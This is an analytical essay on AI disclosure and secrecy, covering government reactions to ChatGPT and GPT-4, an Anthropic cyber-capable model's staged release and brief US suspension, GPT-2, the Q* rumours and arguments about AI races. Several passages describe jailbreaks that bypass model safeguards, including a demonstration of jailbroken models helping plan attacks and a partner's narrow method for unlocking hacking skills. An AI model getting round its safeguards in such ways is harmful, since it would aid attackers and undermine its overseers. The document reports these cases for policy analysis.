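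China published its draft rules soon after its own companies began launching chatbots. The draft would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their models' output, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final rules called for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. These changes softened the rules a lot, but the government had published the draft to collect comments, and consultations are meant to lead to revisions. It could also build on its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, the second of which it had finalised days before ChatGPT came out. With earlier notice, the government would probably have published a similar draft sooner.

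The EU began drafting rules for general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release, although it is often said to have added them to the AI Act in a panic afterwards. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 largely ignored general-purpose models because it regulated AI by its intended use, and these models have no single one. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of national governments, proposed text on them. The governments' common position, which they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, included a section on general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision. Over the next six months, ChatGPT led the Parliament to write specific duties, which France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace with voluntary codes.

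The resulting law set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The official figure for GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, was secret, so lawmakers had to rely on outsiders' estimates to judge whether the threshold covered it.

These reactions suggest that a surprise mostly affects when governments act. What they did depended on what each had already prepared, and New York City, which had prepared nothing, was the only one to make a decision it soon regretted.

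### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview differently from any release in 2023. It announced the model, described its hacking skills at length and then declined to sell it to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February or earlier | Anthropic makes the model available to its staff | Anthropic |
| Late March | A leak of Anthropic's draft material reveals a new tier of models, stronger than its Opus models | Anyone who read the news |
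| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access | Everyone, though only partners can use it |
| April | Anthropic briefs congressional staff in a classified session | One committee's staff |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards | Everyone |
| 12 June | The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions | Everyone |

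The first date comes from counting back from the announcement. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies on reporting the risks of internal deployment, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the internal use at six weeks or more. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when in those weeks its staff found out how good the model was at hacking.

The leak gave people a little under two weeks of extra notice. Fortune reported on draft announcements that Anthropic had left in a publicly readable data store, in which the company warned about the model's cyber skills. This counts as notice because Anthropic wrote the drafts and confirmed that it was testing a new model. But the drafts contained no test results, so security teams could learn little from them about how to defend against the model.

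On 7 April Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. The company gave access to a group of partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own products first. People outside the group had about nine weeks' warning before a Mythos-class model reached the general public on 9 June. They would have had 15 weeks if Anthropic had announced the model on the day its staff got it, so secrecy shortened their warning by at least six weeks. They still had much more warning than the public had with GPT-4.

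Governments reacted to the April announcement mainly by holding meetings. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large American banks that week to make sure they knew about the risk. British financial regulators also held urgent talks. Neither country ordered banks to do anything at that point, so there was no order to reverse, and these reactions don't meet the test for panic. They look like a reasonable use of a few days' warning by bodies that couldn't yet judge the danger for themselves.

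Later in April, Anthropic and OpenAI separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in classified sessions, according to the Turkish outlet A News, which was summarising a report by Axios. These were among the first briefings lawmakers had received from the companies on the cyber threats their new models posed. The sessions covered the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. By then, OpenAI had chosen to release its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. The committee's chair, Representative Andrew Garbarino, had also been holding private roundtables with technology executives, and he praised partnerships between industry and government.

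Another briefing the same week shows how little some members had understood about AI before then. The committee watched a demonstration of how jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been bypassed, could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. A News quotes Representative August Pfluger calling what he saw "very scary". No company had kept this kind of thing secret. People had been jailbreaking public chatbots since the first weeks of ChatGPT, and any researcher could have shown him something similar in 2023. He was surprised because nobody had.

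### The June restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of US export control powers on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable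 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Businesses that had built Fable into their software, including American ones with no foreign staff, suddenly lost access to it.

The government acted because a trusted partner had told it about a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon, and that the government believed the method gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company had heard only a spoken description of one narrow method, which it summarised as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these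 without a jailbreak.

On 26 June the government allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The order easily meets the conditions for speed and reversal. It is harder to say whether it meets the condition about evidence, because the government never published its side and nearly everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business every day. Both accounts could also be true, since a method demonstrated on minor flaws might work on major ones.

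A short suspension can be reasonable even on thin evidence. Officials in that position should compare the cost of the suspension with the harm it is likely to prevent:

suspend if p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the suspension prevents a serious attack, H is the damage that attack would do, and C is the cost of the suspension. Suppose the suspension costs $200 million and the attack would cost $20 billion. The suspension is then worth it if p is above 1%. An official who had just heard that anybody could unlock the world's strongest hacking model might well have estimated p to be higher than that.

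But p is the chance that switching off this model prevents the attack, which may be far lower than the chance of an attack. If other public models can do the same thing, an attacker will use one of them instead, and p is close to zero however dangerous Fable might be. Anthropic made this argument, and it would be decisive if true. Testers could have checked it in a few days by giving the same task to GPT-5.5. No public document shows whether the government failed to run this test before it acted, or ran it and got a different answer from Anthropic's.

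Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a model's hacking skills very broadly, and that it doubted any company could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a product, no company could release a frontier model. This is a sound argument for a different standard, but a weaker one for having no standard. A government could reasonably suspend a model whose safeguards fail badly, provided it has said beforehand what counts as a bad failure.

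The episode had some lasting effects. Companies will remember that the government can shut off a model late on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic also made commitments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick did not say in the letter that Anthropic had repaired the jailbreak, though Gold mentions work on undisclosed risks. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before the launch, so it is unclear how much the agreement added.

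The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". So the government lifted its order on Anthropic within 18 days but kept a larger role in releases than it had in May.

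### Would earlier notice have prevented the June order?

Sudden releases probably don't lead to panicked policy. By 12 June the US government had known about Mythos-class models for at least 66 days. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch it worked with the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary pre-release vetting ten days earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Six more weeks of notice in February and March would have added little to this preparation. The new information on 12 June was that Amazon had found a way round the safeguards, which Anthropic could not have disclosed earlier because it did not know.

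Anthropic had given a more general warning at launch, though, that it did not expect any model's safeguards to be perfect. Officials therefore had good reason to expect that somebody would find a partial jailbreak within days. They could have decided in May who would check a reported jailbreak, how long the check would take and what they would do about each result. They seem to have had no such plan, since the government sent a letter without details.

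In this episode, Anthropic and its customers got no warning, just as the public got none with GPT-4.

Maor's idea of deliberate overreaction offers a different explanation. The administration had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since February over how the military could use its models, and congressional elections were due in November. A government that wanted to look tough on a company it disliked had an opportunity in June. But no public evidence proves that motive, and the retreat after 18 days counts against it somewhat, since a politician gains little credit for toughness by giving in so quickly. The request to limit GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

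### Surprise despite warning

Military historians noticed long ago that warnings often fail to prevent surprise. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued that the surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century succeeded because political leaders did not believe the warnings from their intelligence services. Stalin had plenty of evidence that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union in 1941, but he thought he could avoid war by not provoking Hitler, so he held back the defensive measures that the evidence justified. Betts found similar missed chances before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli wars.

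*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, adds two examples, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It cites research showing that American intelligence clearly warned of both, but that presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognise the warnings because they contradicted the policies those leaders were pursuing.

Betts's argument fits the years before ChatGPT well, when hardly any government responded to GPT-3. Taking the warning seriously would have meant spending money and political effort on a problem few voters had heard of.

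It fits June 2026 less well, because the leaders Betts describes did too little and the US government arguably did too much. The two errors may be related, because an official who has not really believed a warning has no plan and, when the event comes, uses whatever power is most readily available. The June order looks a bit like this, though the officials had at least arranged to test the model.

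Historians' choice of cases is also a problem, because they study warnings that came before an attack and rarely those that no attack followed. Someone who reads only about 1941 will conclude that Stalin was a fool to doubt his spies, without knowing how often they had been wrong. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) also objects to sorting warnings simply into successes and failures. The April announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, was a success for the partners, who could start patching, and for the banks, whose chief executives heard about the danger within days. It did much less for a small software firm without access, which knew for nine weeks that its product might have serious flaws but could not use the model to find them.

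So disclosure is less powerful than critics of secrecy hope, but Betts gives no reason to do without it. The leaders he describes could have acted on their warnings and chose not to. Officials who get no warning don't have that choice, and the banks' meeting in April shows that some officials do act when they are warned.

### Shocks that left something behind

The shock that produced New York City's ban also helped to produce institutions that people on both sides of the argument now rely on. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models on 24 April 2023, less than six weeks after GPT-4 came out. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, launched around an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and in 2026 it was among the groups that tested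 Fable's safeguards before release.

Britain acted about as quickly as New York City did, and with about as little evidence, but its measure lasted, probably in part because the taskforce didn't forbid anything. A ban has to be roughly right from the start because it burdens people immediately, whereas a testing body can begin with a vague idea of the problem and find out what it is. If the danger had turned out to be imaginary, Britain would have spent some money finding that out.

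Policies that governments take time to write do not always last longer. President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, seven and a half months after GPT-4's release. It was long and detailed, and it required companies to report large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The order was not made in panic and still did not last, which is another reason not to infer panic from reversal alone.

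People who defend shocks also say that slow warnings produce nothing, and GPT-3 is strong evidence for that. The EU is a partial counterexample. Its governments drafted text on general-purpose AI in 2021 and 2022, before most voters had heard of it, but left the hard decisions for later. Both the early drafts and the shock seem to have been necessary. The drafts saved the Parliament from having to invent a category of regulated product in a few months, and the hard decisions might well have stayed postponed if ChatGPT had not created pressure to make them.

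In most of these cases, governments used the powers they already had. China had rules on synthetic media that it could extend, and Italy had a data protection law with an authority ready to enforce it. Britain had little law on the subject, but the measure it chose didn't require much. In June 2026, the US government had a voluntary vetting scheme that was ten days old, so it used export controls, which it had previously applied to AI chips and other hardware. The controls reached Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Six more weeks of notice would have been very useful to a government that used them to decide what to do if the safeguards failed.

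## Does secrecy prevent hype and premature alarm?

Secrecy about training methods probably slows a company's rivals a little. It does much less to prevent hype and false alarms, because staff leak, outsiders guess, and companies rarely keep quiet about flattering results. The case for secrecy is still worth taking seriously, and some of the people who have made it are very worried about AI and had no product to protect.

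### Publicity speeds up rivals

If a company publicly demonstrates a model that can do something new, its rivals learn that the capability is possible and that customers want it, and their investors ask why they don't have it too. The rivals may move staff and chips onto the problem and cut short their safety testing, even if they have learned nothing about how the model works.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI studied the risk that an AI race could lower safety standards, spread bad habits through the industry and bring powerful AI sooner. The GPT-4 system card uses the term "acceleration risk" for this and lists it as one reason OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work. OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that a further six months'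 delay would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also admitted that quiet launches may do little when a new ability is easy to use, a lesson it had drawn from recent releases, presumably ChatGPT. OpenAI described its forecasting methods as experimental and published no figures for the size of either effect, so outsiders don't know whether the forecasters expected a quiet launch to slow the race by a week or a year.

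OpenAI could also have delayed GPT-4's release without keeping the model secret. Rivals would have learned something from early exam results, but the most visible scramble that winter followed the release of a usable product. Google announced its chatbot Bard about two months after ChatGPT came out. Delaying a release therefore seems to slow a race more than secrecy does.

### What Anthropic gained by holding back Claude

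Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and it fell behind OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, ChatGPT launched about three months after Anthropic passed up its chance to be first. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, OpenAI had a lead that NDTV and others attribute partly to the delay.

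In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says the company held Claude back because it feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He saw no reason to keep waiting once ChatGPT had started the race, but he thinks "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

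Amodei's estimate is plausible if Claude would have caused the same stir as ChatGPT, which nobody can know. Meta's chatbots caused no such stir that year. He also has an interest in making his company look good. But Anthropic gave up billions of dollars by TIME's reckoning, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a cheaper way.

Secrecy may even have made OpenAI hurry, because a company that can't see what its rivals have may assume the worst. According to press accounts of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. If those accounts are right, OpenAI was racing against products that nobody had announced. Some people have guessed that OpenAI had heard about Claude, though no public evidence confirms it.

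Anthropic's safety researchers could use the extra months, but a school or a ministry that had never heard of Claude could not. TIME points out that the launch Amodei feared would start a race also alerted regulators to dangers that had worried him for years. If Anthropic delayed the race by three months, it probably delayed the regulators' attention by just as long.

In 2023 Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that always waits for others to catch up will seldom start a race, but the public will then first learn of new capabilities from the least cautious developer.

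### Methods and the roadmap argument

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, saying the details could give rivals a roadmap. In the full post, which ETV Bharat carries, he adds that faster rivals would worsen the risks METR worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, calls this a trade-off and says the company is still weighing it.

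The spread of reasoning models suggests he has a point. OpenAI showed its first one in September 2024 and kept the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model about ten weeks later, so the secrecy did not hold it back for long, though it may well have already been working on its own. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method, and within weeks university groups had reproduced the central idea on small models for very little money. A published method helps nearly everyone, while a demonstration may spur on the few companies that are already close.

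Secrecy about the atomic bomb probably helped keep a technical detail from Germany, but it also alerted a Soviet physicist to the project. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in New York not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, wrongly ruled it out, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, correctly guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

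METR responded to Anthropic's redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### A mathematical case for hiding capabilities

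The case for hiding what a model can do is weaker, but one version of it is fairly rigorous. In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

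If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- e is enmity, or how much each team minds losing to the other. At 0 a team is just as happy for its rival to win safely, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader builds in safety of 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.3 instead, its rival could win with safety of just under 0.2, and would prefer that gamble to losing. A leader with a lead of 0.5 can build in five times as much safety. In this model, danger generally rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are level have the strongest reason to take risks.

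In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as several separate policies. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good, and he expected most kinds of openness to do good in the short term because useful technology would spread faster. But sharing source code and scientific results could make the race closer near the time when advanced AI arrives, so that any developer who took a safety measure that slowed it down would risk falling behind. He said only that sharing news of capabilities would "possibly" have the same effect, and the case for that is much weaker.

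The race model also supports a reply to the argument for secrecy. With the lead still at 0.1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.5, as much as if its lead had grown fivefold. Companies can reduce enmity by agreeing to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September, but nobody will trust such an agreement without knowing something about what the others are doing. The model also covers only what the teams know about each other, so it gives no reason to keep the public uninformed once the rivals know.

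### Early alarms wear out trust

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the usual example of an AI company raising a false alarm. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version, fearing that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

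Journalists wrote that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers laughed. Some accused the company of stirring up fear to get attention, while others complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

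The warning was premature but not foolish. GPT-2 could do what OpenAI said it could, and later models did make spam and fake articles much cheaper to write. Because OpenAI announced the model publicly and withheld only the model itself, the episode is weak evidence about whether silence would have been better. It does suggest that people resent warnings they cannot check.

The false-alarm argument is stronger than the mockery of it suggests, because when important training runs are rare, even a fairly accurate warning can be wrong most of the time. Suppose companies do 20 large training runs a year, only one of which produces a model that other people urgently need to prepare for, and that a warning based on early training data catches 90% of the runs that matter and wrongly flags 20% of the others. On average, there would be about four false alarms for every correct warning.

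| | Runs a year | Warnings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that matter | 1 | 0.9 |
| Runs that don't | 19 | 3.8 |
| Total | 20 | 4.7 |

In this invented example, only 0.9 of the 4.7 warnings are correct, about one in five. Although the test sounds good, people who act on its warnings will usually do so needlessly. After four false alarms in a year, a minister may well ignore the next warning. Any warning about a rare event has the same problem unless the test is extremely accurate.

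People accept frequent false alarms in other areas. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters still issue them. But in 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. This is a reason to improve warnings, but hardly anyone would conclude that forecasters should withhold them until a tornado arrives.

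Whether a warning is worth acting on also depends on the response. If a warning has a one in five chance of being right, a response is worth making if it would save more than about five times its cost when the warning is right. Booking a few expert testers easily passes that test, while replacing a bank's computer systems probably doesn't. A company can also warn in stages. Suppose it tests each flagged model after training, and this check confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. It would then confirm 0.81 real and 0.19 false warnings a year, so 81% of confirmed warnings would be right. The two stages together would miss about one real case every five years, compared with one every ten for the early warning alone.

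Early warnings are also more likely to be right if important models become more common. If four of the 20 runs mattered instead of one, the warnings would be right 53% of the time. Early notice of a training run is a better guide now than it was in 2019, when few models did anything that people outside the field had to respond to.

A company that waits for certainty before raising an alarm can raise it too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

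### Badly aimed rules and nervous markets

Some people fear that talk of dangerous models produces bad laws. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI had set off a moral panic, and that established companies would exploit the panic to get rules that kept out competitors. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. In August 2026 he said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei defended on X his company's approach to regulation and to talking about risk. Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

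Anthropic has warned investors of a related risk, that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even remote risks in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one is plausible after the government's order in June.

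Andreessen and Sacks object mainly to how companies describe danger, and their argument gives little support to secrecy. Officials who hear only vague warnings can more easily imagine whatever dangers they like, and companies with privileged access to them have more influence. Detailed test results would let officials write a narrow rule and let critics such as Andreessen point out when a rule went too far.

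Evidence from markets supports secrecy more strongly. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report that estimated the cost of renting chips for its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later, when its chatbot suddenly became popular, many commentators treated the figure as the whole cost of building such a model. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Its shares recovered within months.

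Investors did misread DeepSeek's training figure, at great expense. But the figure had been public for a month, and they reacted only when ordinary people started using the chatbot, much as they had with ChatGPT. If DeepSeek had withheld the figure, investors would still have seen a cheap Chinese chatbot that rivalled American ones, and would have had to guess what it cost to train.

Correct information also moves prices whenever it arrives, so a company that delays it gives insiders longer to trade before everyone else. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, has had to deal with this problem. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a policy under which most staff, after some early chances to sell, must fix the number, price and date of their share sales in advance. Many of them must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice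 the legal minimum. One aim is to let executives discuss sensitive information more freely with employees. The policy lets staff know things without profiting from them, but it does nothing for people outside the company.

Securities law limits what a listed company can say. In the United States, a company that misleads investors about an unfinished model risks lawsuits, and Regulation FD stops it from giving important news to favoured investors or analysts first. These rules may partly explain Anthropic's silence about its log-perplexity. But neither rule stops a company from giving everyone an accurate test result at once, and Regulation FD rather encourages it. The law also made Anthropic disclose more in some respects. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's registration statement, but these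 mention "existential risks to humanity", which is too broad a description for a hospital or bank to prepare for.

### The Q* rumours

The Q* affair is the best evidence that secrecy can create hype. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid, and he returned as chief executive within days. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge, also citing an unnamed source, soon reported that the board had never received one.

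People online knew little more than the name, and they wrote long theories about how Q* worked and whether it was the beginning of superhuman AI. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" and would not explain it. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised an outside law firm's finding that the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. By then the story that he was fired over a terrifying discovery had been circulating for more than three months.

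The Q* rumour was partly accurate. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was far better at mathematics than its earlier models. The reports about Q* had therefore hinted at one of the most important advances of 2024 almost ten months early. But outsiders had no way to separate the accurate claim that OpenAI had a promising way to make models reason from the claim that it threatened humanity.

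Secrecy kept the useful details from the public, but rivals still heard the rumour. OpenAI could have said in November 2023 that a research model was getting better at school mathematics and could not yet do much else. Rivals would have learned little beyond what Reuters had already reported. The main benefit would have been a dull announcement that gave the public little cause for excitement or alarm.

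Q* is only one case. Companies may have kept dozens of other projects quiet without any rumour getting out, and nobody can count them. Q* also became famous partly because OpenAI was in chaos that week. Ordinary leaks get less attention. Anthropic's leaked drafts about Mythos Preview, for example, got less than the official announcement.

A true alarm may also be hard to recognise when rumours are common. An employee who warned that her company's AI was suddenly improving itself would sound much like the people who have wrongly said so for years. She would need documents or test results to convince anyone. If the company had been publishing test results regularly, outsiders could check her claim against them.

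### Announcing a model and withholding it

Critics of AI companies also complain that announcing a powerful model and refusing to release it is marketing. The company can tell customers and investors that it has something extraordinary, while the public has no chance to find the model's weaknesses. Researchers made this charge about GPT-2 in 2019, and it applies just as easily to Mythos Preview. Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was involved both times.

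A marketing motive is hard to rule out, but a warning can be good advertising and still be true. It matters more whether outsiders can check it. Partners such as Microsoft and Google could check whether Mythos Preview had found real flaws in their software, and a patch from a software maker is evidence that a flaw was real. With GPT-2, outsiders could at first only read samples of text and try a smaller model.

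Neither kind of suspicion supports complete silence. If people distrust an announcement because they can't test the model, the company could let independent testers use it and publish their findings without a sales pitch. Companies could also announce disappointing results, since reporting a new model only when it is frighteningly good gives readers a reason to suspect advertising.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

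The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why Daniel Kokotajlo reversed his belief that openness was dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. Kokotajlo had thought that openness would cause an intense race, and that a developer that neglected safety or used its AI to seize power would win it. He had also thought the world would be safer if careful developers stayed ahead and kept quiet.

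He used to expect rivals to speed up when a company announced a milestone, but he now thinks they will go about as fast as they can regardless, and that slowing down would take an international agreement. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about important American advances through spying, whatever the public knows. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy of that kind mostly keeps information from the developer's own citizens.

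He also used to assume that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. If AGI is developed in secret, he expects a few dozen people to judge whether it is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of their concerns matter. A researcher who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had a similar worry, and called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

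He also decided that he had been thinking about openness too simply, as if the only choices were to publish everything or nothing. He now wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and scientists to study them and criticise the company's case that they are safe, while the models themselves stay locked up so that terrorists can't get them. His proposals include:

- a public table of the company's best internal scores, once its models pass an agreed level
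- monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers to every model the company still uses internally
- a published safety case, which employees may criticise in public without asking permission

Kokotajlo accepts that these measures would help some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks companies and governments exaggerate this downside. He says he is not confident in his conclusions, and even less confident in the particular policies.

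His claim that rivals will race regardless is probably too strong. Anthropic waited in 2022, and OpenAI delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating others. If companies sometimes hold back, publicity could sometimes speed them up. But his argument requires only that companies usually know much more about their rivals than the public does. Companies hire one another's staff and watch one another's products closely, and investors talk to several of them. So keeping a capability secret quite likely deprives the public of more warning than it does rivals.

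He also expects leaders to hide progress because they fear a public backlash and because opponents might get them shut down. These motives differ from preventing premature alarm. A company that hides a dangerous ability because the public might object is trying to avoid justified alarm as well as mistaken alarm, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing.

Companies now announce progress partly to attract investors and staff, but these reasons could weaken if AI takes over much of the research. A company would then need fewer people, and it could monitor its AI workers far more closely than human employees. Outsiders could still see its data centres, but one running research looks the same from outside as one serving customers. If Kokotajlo is right about the motives, secrecy may become easier when the public most needs to know.

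### Which secrets the arguments protect

| Argument for secrecy | Withholding training methods | Withholding capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity speeds up rivals | Good reason, since rivals can copy methods | Weak reason, mostly where rivals don't already know |
| Early alarms wear out trust | No reason to hide methods, but some reason to hold back raw forecasts | Reason to wait for tests, but not to stay silent after them |
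| News leads to bad rules or market swings | Little reason, though companies should explain cost figures carefully | Little reason, since officials and investors guess anyway |

Training scale is hard to classify as a method, because a FLOP count reveals little about how to build a model. People can misread the count, as they misread DeepSeek's costs, which is a reason to publish it with an explanation.

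Security can also justify a short delay in disclosing some capabilities, as it does with software flaws. A developer can still announce that its model is good at finding flaws, as Anthropic did in April, while withholding details of the flaws until someone has fixed them.

The hardest cases involve facts that would help both rivals and outsiders. The causes of Anthropic's speed-up partly involve its methods, so McCandlish has good reason to keep them from other developers. But they are also some of the best evidence on whether the speed-up will continue, which governments badly need to know. A subpoena from Congress would at least give lawmakers the information without giving it to rivals, provided the lawmakers could keep it confidential.

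## Who must be told, and how early, for notice to help?

A month's notice of a dangerous model is enough for a well-run IT department to install a patch, but too short for a school system to write guidance and far too short for a parliament to pass a law. Under most arrangements in late 2026, officials get at most a few weeks' notice of a release, or the public learns of it on the day. Several arrangements do not cover models used only by a company's own staff.

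### How long people take to respond

In 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered other federal agencies to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks. Agencies can do that only if a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. People who hear only that a new model is good at finding flaws are at an even earlier stage, because someone has to find the flaws before anyone can fix them.

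Many organisations also take much longer than two weeks to install a patch. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry worm exploited the flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The infected trusts were running versions of Windows without the fix.

Schools need a few months' notice. England's Department for Education published its first statement on generative AI on 29 March 2023, 17 weeks after ChatGPT came out, and New York City's schools took four and a half months to replace their ban on ChatGPT.

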